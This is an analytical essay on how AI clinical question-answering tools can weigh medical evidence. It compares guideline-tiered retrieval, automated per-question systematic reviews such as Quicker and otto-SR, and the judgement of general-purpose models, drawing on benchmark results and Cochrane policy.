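Step 3 is the hardest. Suppose a guideline recommends the invented pneumonia drug for adults in hospital, and a doctor asks about a patient being treated at home. If the check is too loose, the program would accept the recommendation and stop searching, even though the recommendation is for sicker people. If the check is too strict, the program would reject guidelines over trivial differences and answer from a weak study instead.

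A program that stops at the first answer can miss newer evidence. If the guideline dates from 2019 and a large trial in 2025 found the opposite, the program won't find the trial, which is in a lower tier that it never searches.

Tiers share a weakness with the evidence hierarchy in that they sort documents by type, so a poor guideline would outrank an excellent review. Poor guidelines are not rare. Catillon (2017) reports that few producers of guidelines and reviews have adopted the high standards that exist for both. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, give clinicians six questions, including whether a recommendation comes from an up-to-date systematic review, whether its strength suits the certainty of the evidence, and whether conflicts of interest may have influenced it. A developer could ask the same questions before admitting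 a guideline to the top tier.

### Two tests built from tiered sources

Two research teams have described tiered systems in technical detail, but both use them to build tests for language models. Neither system answers clinicians' questions, so the results don't show whether tiered retrieval improves answers.

In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) started from an American guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer. They collected the papers it cites, followed the citations for two more layers, and froze the collection. For each test question, an AI agent searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomized trials, then observational studies. If it finds too little, it loosens the question in a set order, for example by accepting a broader group of patients or a surrogate outcome, while keeping any detail that matters for safety. It notes conflicts in the evidence and how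 certain the evidence is, then writes a marking scheme with a citation for each point. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 marking points.

A search that follows a guideline's citations backward cannot find papers newer than the guideline. That suits a test, which needs a fixed answer key, but a clinical tool built the same way would miss every later trial.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, built from about 40,000 documents sorted into three tiers. Current evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents form the top tier, expert consensus statements the second, and textbooks and validated hospital procedures the third. The top tier gets priority, though the researchers don't describe a strict rule for moving to a lower one. Where guidelines conflict, the researchers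 compare the patients and conditions each one covers, and independent experts settle what remains unclear.

The researchers link claims to sources more thoroughly than an ordinary citation does. Each medical claim in the marking scheme points to a record of one version of one document, with the supporting words and details such as the patients covered, the units and the region. The record keeps the document's tier, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields, so a weak recommendation from a top-tier guideline isn't mistaken for a strong one. When a guideline changes, the researchers can look up every claim that depended on the old version. A clinical tool could use the same records to withdraw or recheck its stored answers.

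The ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested answered 97.5% to 99.7% of multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly. They earned only 29% to 66% of the available points on written cases that stated the clinical question, and 18% to 45% on real laboratory reports without a stated question. On the laboratory reports, they earned on average 77% of the points for spotting the relevant findings but only 16% for recommending what to do next. They also earned 16.5% of the points for matching the findings to evidence, but that score is harder to interpret because a model had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, and the prompts hadn't asked for one.

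These results weaken one part of the case for curated sources. If models can recall the guidelines but apply them poorly, retrieving the right guideline solves only the easier part of the problem. Retrieval still gives clinicians a passage they can check, which a model answering from memory does not.

### How many questions curated sources cover

Curated references cover more than many doctors expect. Viegas Dias and colleagues collected 206 clinical questions from 31 doctors at two family practices in Lisbon. Curated references answered 187 of them (91%), guidelines answered three more, and a primary study answered one. The remaining 15 had no answer within the time limit. The median search took four minutes, whereas clinicians spend less than three minutes searching on average.

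However, most of these questions were fairly easy. In 132, doctors wanted general knowledge about a condition, test or treatment, which a good textbook might supply. The other 74 concerned specific clinical decisions. Only 11 of those led to a strong recommendation and 18 to a weak one. For the rest, the source gave no rating or offered several recommendations.

In *Straight to the point*, an evaluation of the curated reference DynaMedex, pharmacists found answers to 259 of 265 questions about diseases. Some questions came from exam-preparation material and the product's own search records, which probably made them easier. Guidelines appeared in 72% of the relevant answers, so a tool confined to guidelines would have had less material to use. This may explain why coverage was so high in this evaluation even though Izcovich (2017) describes a scarcity of trustworthy guidelines for clinicians'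 daily questions. The editors of a curated reference write about whatever doctors are likely to ask, while a guideline panel chooses a limited set of questions.

The most direct comparison of curated sources with searching the literature is a small randomized trial from 2011, *To Compare PubMed Clinical Queries and UpToDate in Teaching Information Mastery*. Residents found relevant answers to 76% of questions with UpToDate and 43% with PubMed's Clinical Queries filter, and they found answers faster with UpToDate. The trial supports curated sources for people searching by hand, but it is weaker evidence about software that can read hundreds of abstracts in a minute.

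Coverage is also uneven. *Prioritising Cochrane reviews to be updated with health equity focus* looked for Cochrane reviews on 42 conditions responsible for major global health inequities. For 13 of them, including rabies, leprosy, sleeping sickness and snakebite, the researchers found no review that assessed deaths and included a standard table of findings. Other kinds of review may exist for these conditions, but a doctor treating snakebite is likely to get less from a curated tool than a doctor treating asthma.

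### How fast recommendations go out of date

How quickly a recommendation becomes unreliable depends heavily on its subject. In *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, researchers checked 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines on depression, childhood obesity, prostate cancer and stroke. After four to five years, 25 of them (22%) potentially needed an update because of new research. If recommendations age at a steady rate, that is about 5% a year, and half would potentially need an update after roughly 13 years.

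COVID-19 recommendations changed far faster. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations in "living" guidelines, which panels revise as new evidence appears. Half lasted no more than 739 days, and half of the recommendations on treatment lasted no more than 354. Close monitoring probably shortened these lifespans, since panels that check constantly find reasons to revise sooner. The two studies measured different things, but together they show that a single expiry date for all guidelines would discard sound advice in one field and keep obsolete advice in another.

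Reviews also go out of date, sometimes before they are published. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* reports that this often happened early in the pandemic, even to accelerated reviews. More frequent updating would help, but Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, told the magazine that the current way of producing reviews is "not sustainable".

### When guidelines disagree

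It is uncertain how often guidelines disagree. Catillon notes that some questions have several reviews and guidelines, "sometimes contradictory", while others have none of high quality. Publications on spinal manipulation conflict, and a more familiar example is blood pressure. American guidelines have defined high blood pressure as 130/80 or above since 2017, while the ESC panel, which read much the same trials, kept the threshold at 140/90 in its 2024 guideline.

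A tool that uses one organization's guidelines can't show such a conflict. A doctor who asks ESC Chat about a patient with a reading of 135/85 should get a faithful account of the European position, but may never learn that American cardiologists would make a different diagnosis. A tool that searches several organizations' guidelines can show the conflict, but then it has to explain the disagreement or choose between the guidelines, which is the sort of judgement this approach was meant to leave to experts.

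### How much of the evidence is certain

Even the best syntheses often reach uncertain conclusions. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) took a random 35% of the Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and early 2021. They examined 1,567 interventions that reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care, and recorded the highest GRADE rating for each.

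| Best GRADE rating | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High, for the first main outcome listed | 158 | 10.1% |
| High, for another main outcome | 31 | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 472 | 30.1% |
| Low | 533 | 34.0% |
| Very low | 373 | 23.8% |

Only 87 interventions (5.6%) had high-certainty evidence on the first main outcome, showed a statistically significant benefit and were judged effective by the reviewers. The reviews covered harms even less well, giving figures for just 577 interventions (36.8%), so a tool that relies on them will often have nothing to report about side effects.

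Low certainty means that nobody knows well enough whether a treatment works, though readers could easily take the paper's title to mean that most treatments don't work. For judging a question-answering system, 10.1% is a better figure than 5.6%, because high-certainty evidence that a treatment brings no clear benefit is a useful answer too. The share of everyday prescriptions with good evidence could be quite different, because the sample counts a rarely used remedy the same as a common drug and leaves out 684 interventions that reviewers compared with another active treatment.

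Other counts are similar. *GRADE Use in Evidence Syntheses Published in High-Impact-Factor Gynecology and Obstetrics Journals* found that, of 946 outcomes, 11.6% had high-certainty evidence and 42.3% had very low. HealthExec's *Only 18% of clinical recommendations are evidence-based* reports that 18% of the recommendations in Essential Evidence, another curated reference, were based on consistent, high-quality evidence. Many reviews don't rate certainty at all. *Characteristics of the sources, evaluation, and grading of the certainty of evidence* found that only 6.6% of a sample of public health reviews did.

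The figures show that the answers in a curated source can't all be assumed to be settled. A tool that gives a recommendation without its certainty rating will make it sound more certain than the experts who wrote it judged it to be. This isn't a reason to go back to the individual studies, because if a careful review of eight trials leaves reviewers unsure, reading three of those trials won't give anyone good reason to be surer.

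### When no guideline covers the question

Supporters of this approach can accept the gaps and still argue that replying "no guideline covers this" is safer than improvising an answer. *GAPS* offers some support. GPT-5 scored 0.72 out of 1 on factual questions but 0.45 where the evidence was sparse or conflicting, and the other four models scored below 0.35 on those uncertain questions. Claude Opus 4's rate of the most dangerous errors, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, was 3.3% on factual questions and 25% on uncertain ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no such errors. There were only seven uncertain questions, and much stronger models have since replaced all five, so it is unclear how large the danger is today.

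The reply fails when the patient can't wait for a guideline. Chen and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman with a 1 cm ground-glass nodule, a hazy spot on a lung scan that can be an early cancer. No guideline directly addresses her case, but her doctor still has to choose between scanning again, operating and waiting until after the birth. A more useful tool would point out the gap, show the general advice on such nodules and any guidance on scans during pregnancy, and label both as indirect. A clinician who gets only a refusal may turn to another AI tool, and Hudis himself observed that most of these tools will almost always give an answer, accurate or not.

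It also doesn't protect against outdated guidelines. If the program finds an old recommendation that fits the patient, it doesn't report a gap, and the clinician receives outdated advice cited to a reputable source. The program could reduce this risk by searching for trials and safety warnings published since the guideline, but it would then be using primary studies.

Finally, a missing guideline is easy to mistake for an absence of evidence. There may be four good trials that no panel has considered yet. A tool that reports only that no guideline exists leaves these trials out, and one that moves down a tier of evidence to find them needs a way to appraise and combine their results.

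## The case for a new evidence synthesis for each question

When no panel has considered the trials on a question, a program could run the whole manual process, from framing the question to rating the pooled result. Supporters argue that only the full process counts as synthesis. A system that ranks its ten best-matching passages has no way to determine whether they cover all the trials or a third of them. A guideline panel looks at all the trials, but only for the questions it chose and up to the date of its search. A synthesis made for one question can include a trial published last month and fit the patient's age and kidney function. It can also record each decision so that someone can check it.

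Labor used to be the obstacle to writing a new synthesis for each question. *From 10,000 Q&As in 15 Years to 5,000 in 16 Weeks*, a post by jrbtrip on Trip Database's blog, describes two earlier services whose staff answered about 10,000 clinicians' questions over 15 years and spent four to six hours on each. Language models can now attempt every step, and several teams have built systems that take a typed question and produce a finished synthesis.

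### Quicker, from question to recommendation

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Clinical Recommendations*, described Quicker, a system that follows the steps of guideline development. To test it, they built a benchmark, Q2CRBench-3, from the development records of three guidelines, on rheumatoid arthritis, dementia and chronic kidney disease. The records cover nearly 26,200 retrieved papers, of which the guideline teams excluded 99.49%. The records also document the later steps, so the researchers could compare Quicker with the experts at each phase.

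Quicker first puts the question in PICO form. On 81 questions from the arthritis guideline, it scored over 75% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and surplus words. The questions did not state outcomes, so the researchers could not test that element.

In the search phase, a language model expands each concept into search terms, runs a query on PubMed and revises it up to five times based on the results. These searches found an average of 59.4% of the studies the guidelines had included, compared with 57.8% for the experts' own search strategies. Both figures are low, partly because the test covered only MEDLINE, while the guideline teams had searched several databases. A clinician using Quicker would normally get only the PubMed search. If just one relevant study exists, a search with this sensitivity has about a 41% chance of missing it and reporting a gap in the research.

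Quicker then screens titles and abstracts. The model judges each record three times, and the record goes forward if enough of the judgements favor it. When two favorable judgements were required and the model was prompted to reason step by step, Quicker kept 94.7% of the relevant papers, but only 12% of the papers it kept were relevant. With a simpler prompt, it kept 87.0% of the relevant papers, and 29% of the papers it kept were relevant. The test used samples of 100 records per question, including every relevant paper. A real search can return thousands of records, so far more irrelevant papers would get through.

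Quicker checks whether the patients, treatment and comparison in each full text match the question. When all three had to match, it kept every relevant dementia paper and 97.7% of those on kidney disease, but only 66.3% of those on arthritis. Most of the wrongly excluded papers were indirect evidence, such as studies of somewhat different patients. Requiring only two matches recovered nearly all of these papers but let in many more irrelevant ones.

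Evidence assessment was the weakest phase after the search. Quicker almost always identified a study's design and type of outcome correctly, but it got only 71.6% of 332 numerical values right, and pooling depends on those values. Two rheumatologists using Quicker got about 80% right, more than without it, though this test covered only 60 values.

To test Quicker's recommendations, Li and colleagues gave the same evidence tables to Quicker and to six clinicians, who ranged from postgraduates to associate chief physicians. Three senior physicians judged Quicker's recommendations on five arthritis questions more comprehensive and coherent than the clinicians'. Quicker and most of the clinicians agreed only moderately with the published guideline. The results suggest that Quicker writes recommendations well when given a good evidence table, but they don't show whether the tables it makes are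 good.

One postgraduate then used the whole system on four arthritis questions, reviewing and correcting its output along the way. Each question took 20 to 40 minutes, including an average of 19 minutes for Quicker to run, whereas a guideline panel takes months. The recommendations largely agreed with existing guidelines, but four questions and one user are too few to establish how often the answers are right. Li and colleagues call Quicker a proof of concept whose output needs careful review. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and current models would probably do better.

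### otto-SR and twelve Cochrane reviews

otto-SR is a system for producing full systematic reviews. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared it with graduate-level researchers on screening and data extraction:

| Task | Test material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping eligible studies | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
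| Rejecting ineligible ones | The same citations | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The researchers then had otto-SR reproduce and update all 12 reviews in an issue of Cochrane reviews, which meant screening 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64. The median number of studies it wrongly excluded per review was zero. Two people checked every discrepancy. With the verified data, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost its significance in one.

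A small shift can make a result gain or lose statistical significance, so these three changes do not necessarily mean that doctors should treat patients differently. They still support doing fresh syntheses, because even reviews by a highly regarded organization were missing studies that affected the result. otto-SR's project summary, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports that the original authors had probably missed a median of two eligible studies per review.

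According to the same summary, the work took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by hand, and the performance was autonomous and "superhuman". In their later, more cautious abstract, Cao and colleagues make clear that people verified the data behind the new results. Those people probably had substantial work to do. If otto-SR rejected ineligible papers as accurately as in the first test, about 3,000 of them would still have passed, many times the number of eligible studies. The system also starts from search results that a user uploads, so its accuracy figures do not cover searching, the step where Quicker lost the most studies. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released the system to the public as of 2026, so the results are hard for others to repeat.

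### How much evidence reaches the final report

Other systems have lost far more studies during screening. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a test from 422 meta-analyses published in Nature Portfolio journals and ran AI systems on 86 of them. The systems had to find, among 140,585 PubMed records, the studies that the original reviewers had included.

One pipeline, ProtoMA, used GPT-5.4 to follow the reviewers' steps. It retrieved 79.3% of the right studies, but its screening kept only 49.0% of those, and the final report listed 39.3% of all the right studies. In a simpler method, GPT-5.4 received the top 200 titles and abstracts and wrote a report in one step. Those reports listed 48.4% of the right studies, and the best result from any system was 51.2%. Even when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the right studies, its reports listed just 48.0% of them.

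These results weaken the claim that a program produces a better synthesis by imitating reviewers' steps. The simpler method had one advantage, because it received the original reviewers' eligibility criteria and ProtoMA had to write its own. But withholding the criteria changed the simpler method's coverage by only one percentage point. ProtoMA's poor screening compared with otto-SR's may have more to do with its reliance on titles and abstracts, and with MetaSyn's topics, which extend well beyond clinical trials.

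A system can also choose the right study and take the wrong result from it. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four systems on seven reviews, starting at data extraction. Their system, MetaRigor, links every number to its study, comparison, patients, outcome and time point, and uses ordinary code for calculations. It correctly reported 72% of the 2,133 facts in the answer key, and 83% of the facts it reported were correct. For Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, the figures were 61% and 74%.

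One of the errors concerned SELECT2, a trial of clot removal in patients with large strokes. OpenHands, another general-purpose agent, reported deaths in hospital as deaths within 90 days. The risk ratio was 0.93 either way, so the pooled effect would look normal, but the risk of death after the procedure appeared as 24% instead of 38%. A clinician who checked the citation would find the wrong figures printed in the trial report, under a different heading. For another trial, *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026), an open-source pipeline, recorded 58 patients as dead or severely disabled instead of 36. That error carried through to the pipeline's statistics and written report.

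### How errors build up

If a synthesis has five steps, each right 95% of the time, and errors in one step do not affect the chance of errors in another, the chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

Nearly one in four syntheses would contain an error. Each step would have to be right 99% of the time for 95% of syntheses to be free of errors.

The loss of relevant studies also compounds across phases. Quicker's search found 59.4% of the relevant studies, its screening kept 94.7%, and its full-text check kept up to 95.7%. Multiplying these rates leaves about 54% of the relevant studies. This is a rough estimate because the researchers tested the phases separately, but improving the screening would help little while the search misses about two in five relevant studies.

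Extraction is a single step with many chances for error. Pooling five trials takes 20 numbers, because each trial has two groups and each group needs a count of events and a count of patients. If errors were independent, otto-SR's accuracy of 93.1% per data point would give it about a 24% chance of getting all 20 right, and the human researchers' 79.7% would give them about a 1% chance. Errors tend to cluster in badly reported papers, so the real chances are probably higher. Most human reviews probably contain at least one wrong number, but a review can still be useful if its errors don't change the answer much.

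The three invented pneumonia trials show how much this can vary.

| Error | Pooled effect on deaths per 1,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 24 fewer (44 fewer to 3 fewer) |
| Screening drops trial A | 31 fewer (67 fewer to 4 more) |
| Extraction swaps the two groups in trial A | 3 more (17 fewer to 24 more) |

Leaving out the largest trial makes the estimated benefit bigger but less certain. Entering that trial's two groups the wrong way round removes the estimated benefit, even though the other two trials are entered correctly and the calculation has no errors.

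Human checks between steps can prevent much of this. If a checker catches four out of five errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and about 95% of syntheses come out free of errors. A check at the end is less effective because the finished answer hides many errors, such as a trial that the screening dropped. If a final check catches three errors in ten, the share of error-free syntheses rises only from 77% to 84%. A checker short of time should start with the largest trials and the borderline exclusions.

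Some developers use additional AI agents for the checking. *AutoSynthesis*, by Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), has a separate agent that validates the extracted statistics before another pools them. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a recent review of heart-scan research, used an AI agent to screen 1,415 records, of which it rejected 1,280. A second agent session re-screened the rejected records and flagged 125 for reassessment. A third session then assessed those 125 without access to the second's decisions.

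Such checks work best when the checker makes different mistakes from the first model. MetaRigor uses two different models to screen papers, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On full texts, this pair had an F1 score of 76.2%, compared with 71.0% with Luna in both roles and 58.7% with DeepSeek in both.

### What Cochrane and its allies permit

The organizations that publish systematic reviews accept AI as an aid but do not want it used unsupervised. Cochrane and three allied bodies issued a joint policy in November 2025, set out in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025). The policy lets review authors use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigor of their methods. They remain responsible for the result, must keep people overseeing the work, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

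The Cochrane group for rapid reviews, which use shortened methods to save time, went further and told reviewers not to automate any step fully. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) cited research in which AI tools made wrong inclusion decisions in 0% to 29% of cases (median 10%) and extracted 4% to 31% of data incorrectly (median 14%). They also acknowledged that people make mistakes in up to half of the data they extract, and that a single person screening abstracts will probably miss some eligible studies, so they encouraged reviewers who work alone to use AI as a second checker.

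The RAISE guidelines, which both groups endorse, became more specific in March 2026. According to Cochrane's summary, reviewers may use AI agents that search the literature, such as Elicit and Undermind, to explore a topic but not for formal evidence retrieval. Quicker's search would not meet these guidelines unless a person took over the formal search.

Cochrane is also testing whether its caution is justified. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol for a study that compares AI tools with human-only work on screening and extraction in real Cochrane reviews. The study will measure accuracy, time and the impact of errors. Cochrane can drop a tool that falls short and add another. Cochrane chose two products, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. National Academies slides show that otto-SR was shortlisted but not chosen. Cochrane planned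 to have results in the latter part of 2026.

These bodies produce reviews by hand, so they have an interest in the standards they defend. But their demand for evidence is reasonable, since developers ran most of the favorable tests. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found that such reports rarely came with safeguards that others could check. Their group includes Christian Cao, who leads otto-SR.

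### Time, cost and paywalls

Quicker is fast for an evidence synthesis, but its 19-minute running time is about six times as long as clinicians usually spend on a search, not counting human checking. Faster models and more parallel processing could shorten the run, but they would not speed up the checking nearly as much. In the four-question test, checking took between 10% and 56% of the total time. A hospital doctor planning tomorrow's treatment could wait 40 minutes, but that is too long for a family doctor with the patient in the room.

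The computing cost of one review is small, but it would add up over millions of questions. Lin and Yeh estimate $15 to $30 in model fees for a review of five to ten studies. By Patel and colleagues' figures, OpenEvidence's users ask about 28 million questions a month. At those rates, a new synthesis for every question would cost roughly $420 million to $830 million a month. Model prices change quickly, and many questions are simple or repeated, so a real service would pay much less. Even then, a company would have little reason to run the same synthesis thousands of times.

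Faster computing doesn't give a program access to paywalled papers. Only 57.0% of the papers in MetaSyn's collection had full text in PubMed Central, a free archive. If ten trials bear on a question, a program limited to free papers might read six in full and have too little information to judge the risk of bias in the other four. Quicker lets users upload papers they have access to, which helps a guideline team more than a doctor between appointments. Gartlehner and colleagues add that reviewers have to check that copyright and license terms allow them to put a paper through an AI tool.

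### Preparing reviews in advance

Doing the synthesis before anyone asks the question would avoid much of this difficulty. A publisher could choose common questions, license the full texts, run the automated steps overnight and pay people to check the results. A clinician would then get the finished synthesis in seconds. An hour of expert checking, which is expensive for one patient, would cost little per use if 10,000 clinicians used the result.

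The program can then keep each review up to date by screening new papers as they appear. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested this on a living review. The model kept every study that the reviewers finally included and cut the screening work for updates by about 80%. Data extraction remained difficult, so a person would still need to check the numbers from each new trial before using them to update the answer.

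A prepared review is close to a curated reference with faster updates, and both require someone to predict the question. In the Lisbon practices, curated references already answered 91% of doctors' questions, so the case for synthesis on demand is strongest for the rest, such as questions about rare combinations of diseases or a drug whose first trials came out last month. These questions may have only a few relevant studies, so a single missed trial can change the answer.

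A system that produces a new synthesis for each question could still extract and check the data from each trial just once, when the trial is published, and store the results under the trial's registration number. For each new question, it would then only have to choose the trials that fit the patient and pool them, which takes seconds. This would remove most of the extraction errors and much of the waiting, but the choice of trials would still be automatic, so the clinician would need to see which trials the system had included, which close matches it had left out and why, and whether anyone had checked that choice.

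## The case for leaving the judgement to general-purpose models

Each remedy described so far adds something to the language model, such as a quality score, a restricted library or a series of review steps. A developer could instead give a strong general-purpose model the question and a search tool, and let it decide which studies to rely on.

Supporters can argue that a general-purpose model can already judge study quality. It was almost certainly trained on reviewers' handbooks, GRADE guidance and decades of published criticism of individual trials. It can also weigh a study according to the question being asked, whereas a fixed rule treats every question alike. For example, a question about rare liver damage calls for large cohort studies and case reports, while a question about survival calls for trials.

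Fixed rules can also do harm, as with the formula that favored papers in *JAMA* or the agreement check that could discard the only sound trial. Extra steps can hinder a strong model, as the pipeline based on reviewers' work did for GPT-5.4 in MetaSyn. Models improve every few months, so a rule that makes up for one model's weakness may limit the next model.

Some recent results support this view. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covered research on microbes and cancer, GPT-5's appraisals of papers came closest to those of specialists. Its answers were also 92.3% stable when the researchers asked it eight of the questions 30 times for each of two papers. For several questions, it alternated between the experts' consensus and the view of the one expert who disagreed.

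*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to find the original studies on questions that Cochrane reviews had answered. The chatbots found 39.2% of the studies the reviewers had included, but only 5.0% of those they had considered and excluded. This suggests some ability to pick suitable studies, although reviewers often exclude a study for having the wrong patients or design rather than for being badly run. The chatbots also favored larger trials, which tend to be better known.

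The main dispute is whether models can tell strong evidence from weak without help and adjust their answers accordingly. In the experiments on spin, many models could identify abstracts with overstated findings but still gave inflated ratings.

### Giving models the same studies as the reviewers

The most direct test is to give a model the studies behind a systematic review, withhold the review and compare the conclusions. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, using a benchmark called MedEvidence. They turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions about how an outcome under one treatment compares with the outcome under another. The model chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. It doesn't need to search for studies, because it receives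 the ones the reviewers relied on.

The researchers tested 24 models. DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the gap is too small to show which of the two is better. DeepSeek V3 outscored DeepSeek R1, a version trained to reason step by step, and extra medical training usually made models worse. Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, but gained little beyond that.

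Models were least accurate when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. They tended to choose a plausible but more definite answer. They were also less accurate when the reviewers had less certainty in the evidence, which is when careful appraisal matters most.

Agreement between the individual studies and the reviewers' answer made an even larger difference. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every study supported that answer on its own, and 41.21% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues concluded that models lack the scepticism human experts apply to weak findings.

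The gap is real, but it is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The researchers decided whether a study agreed with the review by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. The "no agreement" group therefore consists of questions that DeepSeek V3 had already got wrong from every study separately, which makes a low score with all the studies together more likely.

Some of these questions may also require combining tr	ial results rather than doubting them, as with the three pneumonia trials that showed a clear benefit only when pooled. A model that answered "no difference" would have failed to combine the numbers, which is a different fault from trusting a bad study.

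The answer key can also penalize caution. When reviewers wrote "no significant difference", the annotators recorded the answer as "no difference". Pneumonia trial A shows no significant difference, but its 95% interval runs from 45 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 5 more. A careful reader would call that effect uncertain, which would be wrong according to a key made this way.

Polzak and colleagues also tried a more detailed prompt, instructing the models to summarize each study's design and patients and to grade the evidence using a set of definitions. The models still did much better when the studies agreed with the review, so asking them to grade the evidence did not solve the problem.

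This result counts against the idea that models will weigh evidence properly if told to. But it also fits the claim that grading adds little, at least when the same model assigns the grades from the same text. For about two thirds of the 329 studies, that text was only an abstract, with few details of the methods. A narrower instruction may work better, as it did in the spin experiments.

All the models in MedEvidence date from May 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The scores show how those older models handled the studies they were given, and can't be taken as estimates for current models.

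### Naming the quality of the evidence

A model might reach the right conclusion but misjudge how well the evidence supports it. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested this with questions from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly but classified the quality of the evidence correctly for only 38.8%. For GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the figures were 60.3% and 32.1%.

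In this test GPT-5 saw only the question, so it had to recall or guess how the reviewers had rated the evidence. The figure of 38.8% therefore doesn't measure how well it appraises studies. One of the five possible labels was "missing", for abstracts that gave no rating, and a clinical question doesn't show whether the abstract gives one. GPT-4o produced the answer key, and in a hand check of 100 questions, 86 were fully consistent with the abstract. The result is most relevant to a clinician who asks a model to answer from memory and then to say how good the evidence is.

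GPT-5 also tended to err by giving definite answers. It recognized only 37% of the questions for which the review had found too little evidence. When it answered "no evidence", it was wrong 70% of the time. It was especially poor at recognizing reviews that reported disagreement between trials and observational studies, with an F1 score of 0.13.

GPT-5 was also more accurate on widely cited reviews, getting 79.1% right among those with more than 100 citations and 59.1% among those with fewer than ten. Wang and Chen found no steady improvement for older reviews, so this is probably because models learn widely discussed findings better. A model working from memory may therefore be least reliable on obscure questions, which clinicians are also least likely to know the answers to.

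The results were better for recommendations from the American Heart Association. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model gave an average of just over 4 to recommendations backed by several trials, about 3.9 to those with moderate evidence, and 3.6 to 3.8 to those with limited data or expert opinion. The order is right, but the scores are so close that a reader would hardly notice the difference. The wording of the recommendations may have helped the model, because the association uses set phrases such as "is reasonable" to signal how strong a recommendation is.

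Wang and Chen then asked GPT-5 again about 500 questions it had answered wrongly, this time giving it abstracts to read. It corrected 79% of its answers when given the abstract of the right Cochrane review, 23% when given the top three abstracts from a PubMed search that excluded that review, and 10% when given random abstracts. Some of the improvement therefore came from asking again. GPT-5 made good use of an expert appraisal, but gained much less from the papers an ordinary search found.

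### Evidence grades inside the model

A model might encode that a claim is weak without showing it in its answers. If so, a better prompt or a small amount of training might make its answers reflect this. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for such information in 22 open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

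As a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called its internal state. Tayebi Arasteh recorded these numbers at the last word of short medical claims that already had an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. Without changing the language model, he trained a simple statistical program, called a linear probe, to predict the grade from a weighted sum of the numbers. He trained the probe on 14,425 claims and tested it on 3,093 others. Separately, he asked each model to state the grade.

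He measured the probes by AUROC. For a single grade, this is the probability that a probe gives a higher score for that grade to a randomly chosen claim that has it than to a randomly chosen claim that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The median probe averaged 71.8% across the four grades.

The models' stated grades were no better than chance. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 47.1% for the probes on the same claims, and they had almost no correlation with the real grades. Giving the models eight worked examples did not help much. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave no usable set of grades, either because they did not follow the format or because they gave nearly every claim the same grade.

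Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would be 48.5% accurate, slightly better than the typical probe. The ranking scores (AUROC) are better evidence that the probes found something, since always giving the same answer would score only 50%.

To test whether the probes had found an understanding of evidence or just a pattern in the wording, Tayebi Arasteh trained another program that didn't use a language model. It counted words and short runs of letters in each claim, gave more weight to unusual ones, and predicted the grade from the counts. It scored 78.9%, well above the median probe. Adding a model's internal states to the counts did not improve the prediction for any of the 22 models.

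The probes also failed when the wording changed. The claims came from sources with three different grading systems, including a US panel on preventive care and a database of trial reports. When a probe was trained on two systems and tested on the third, its score fell to 52.0%, close to chance. A probe that detected evidence strength should work across grading systems, but the signal came largely from the vocabulary of the claims.

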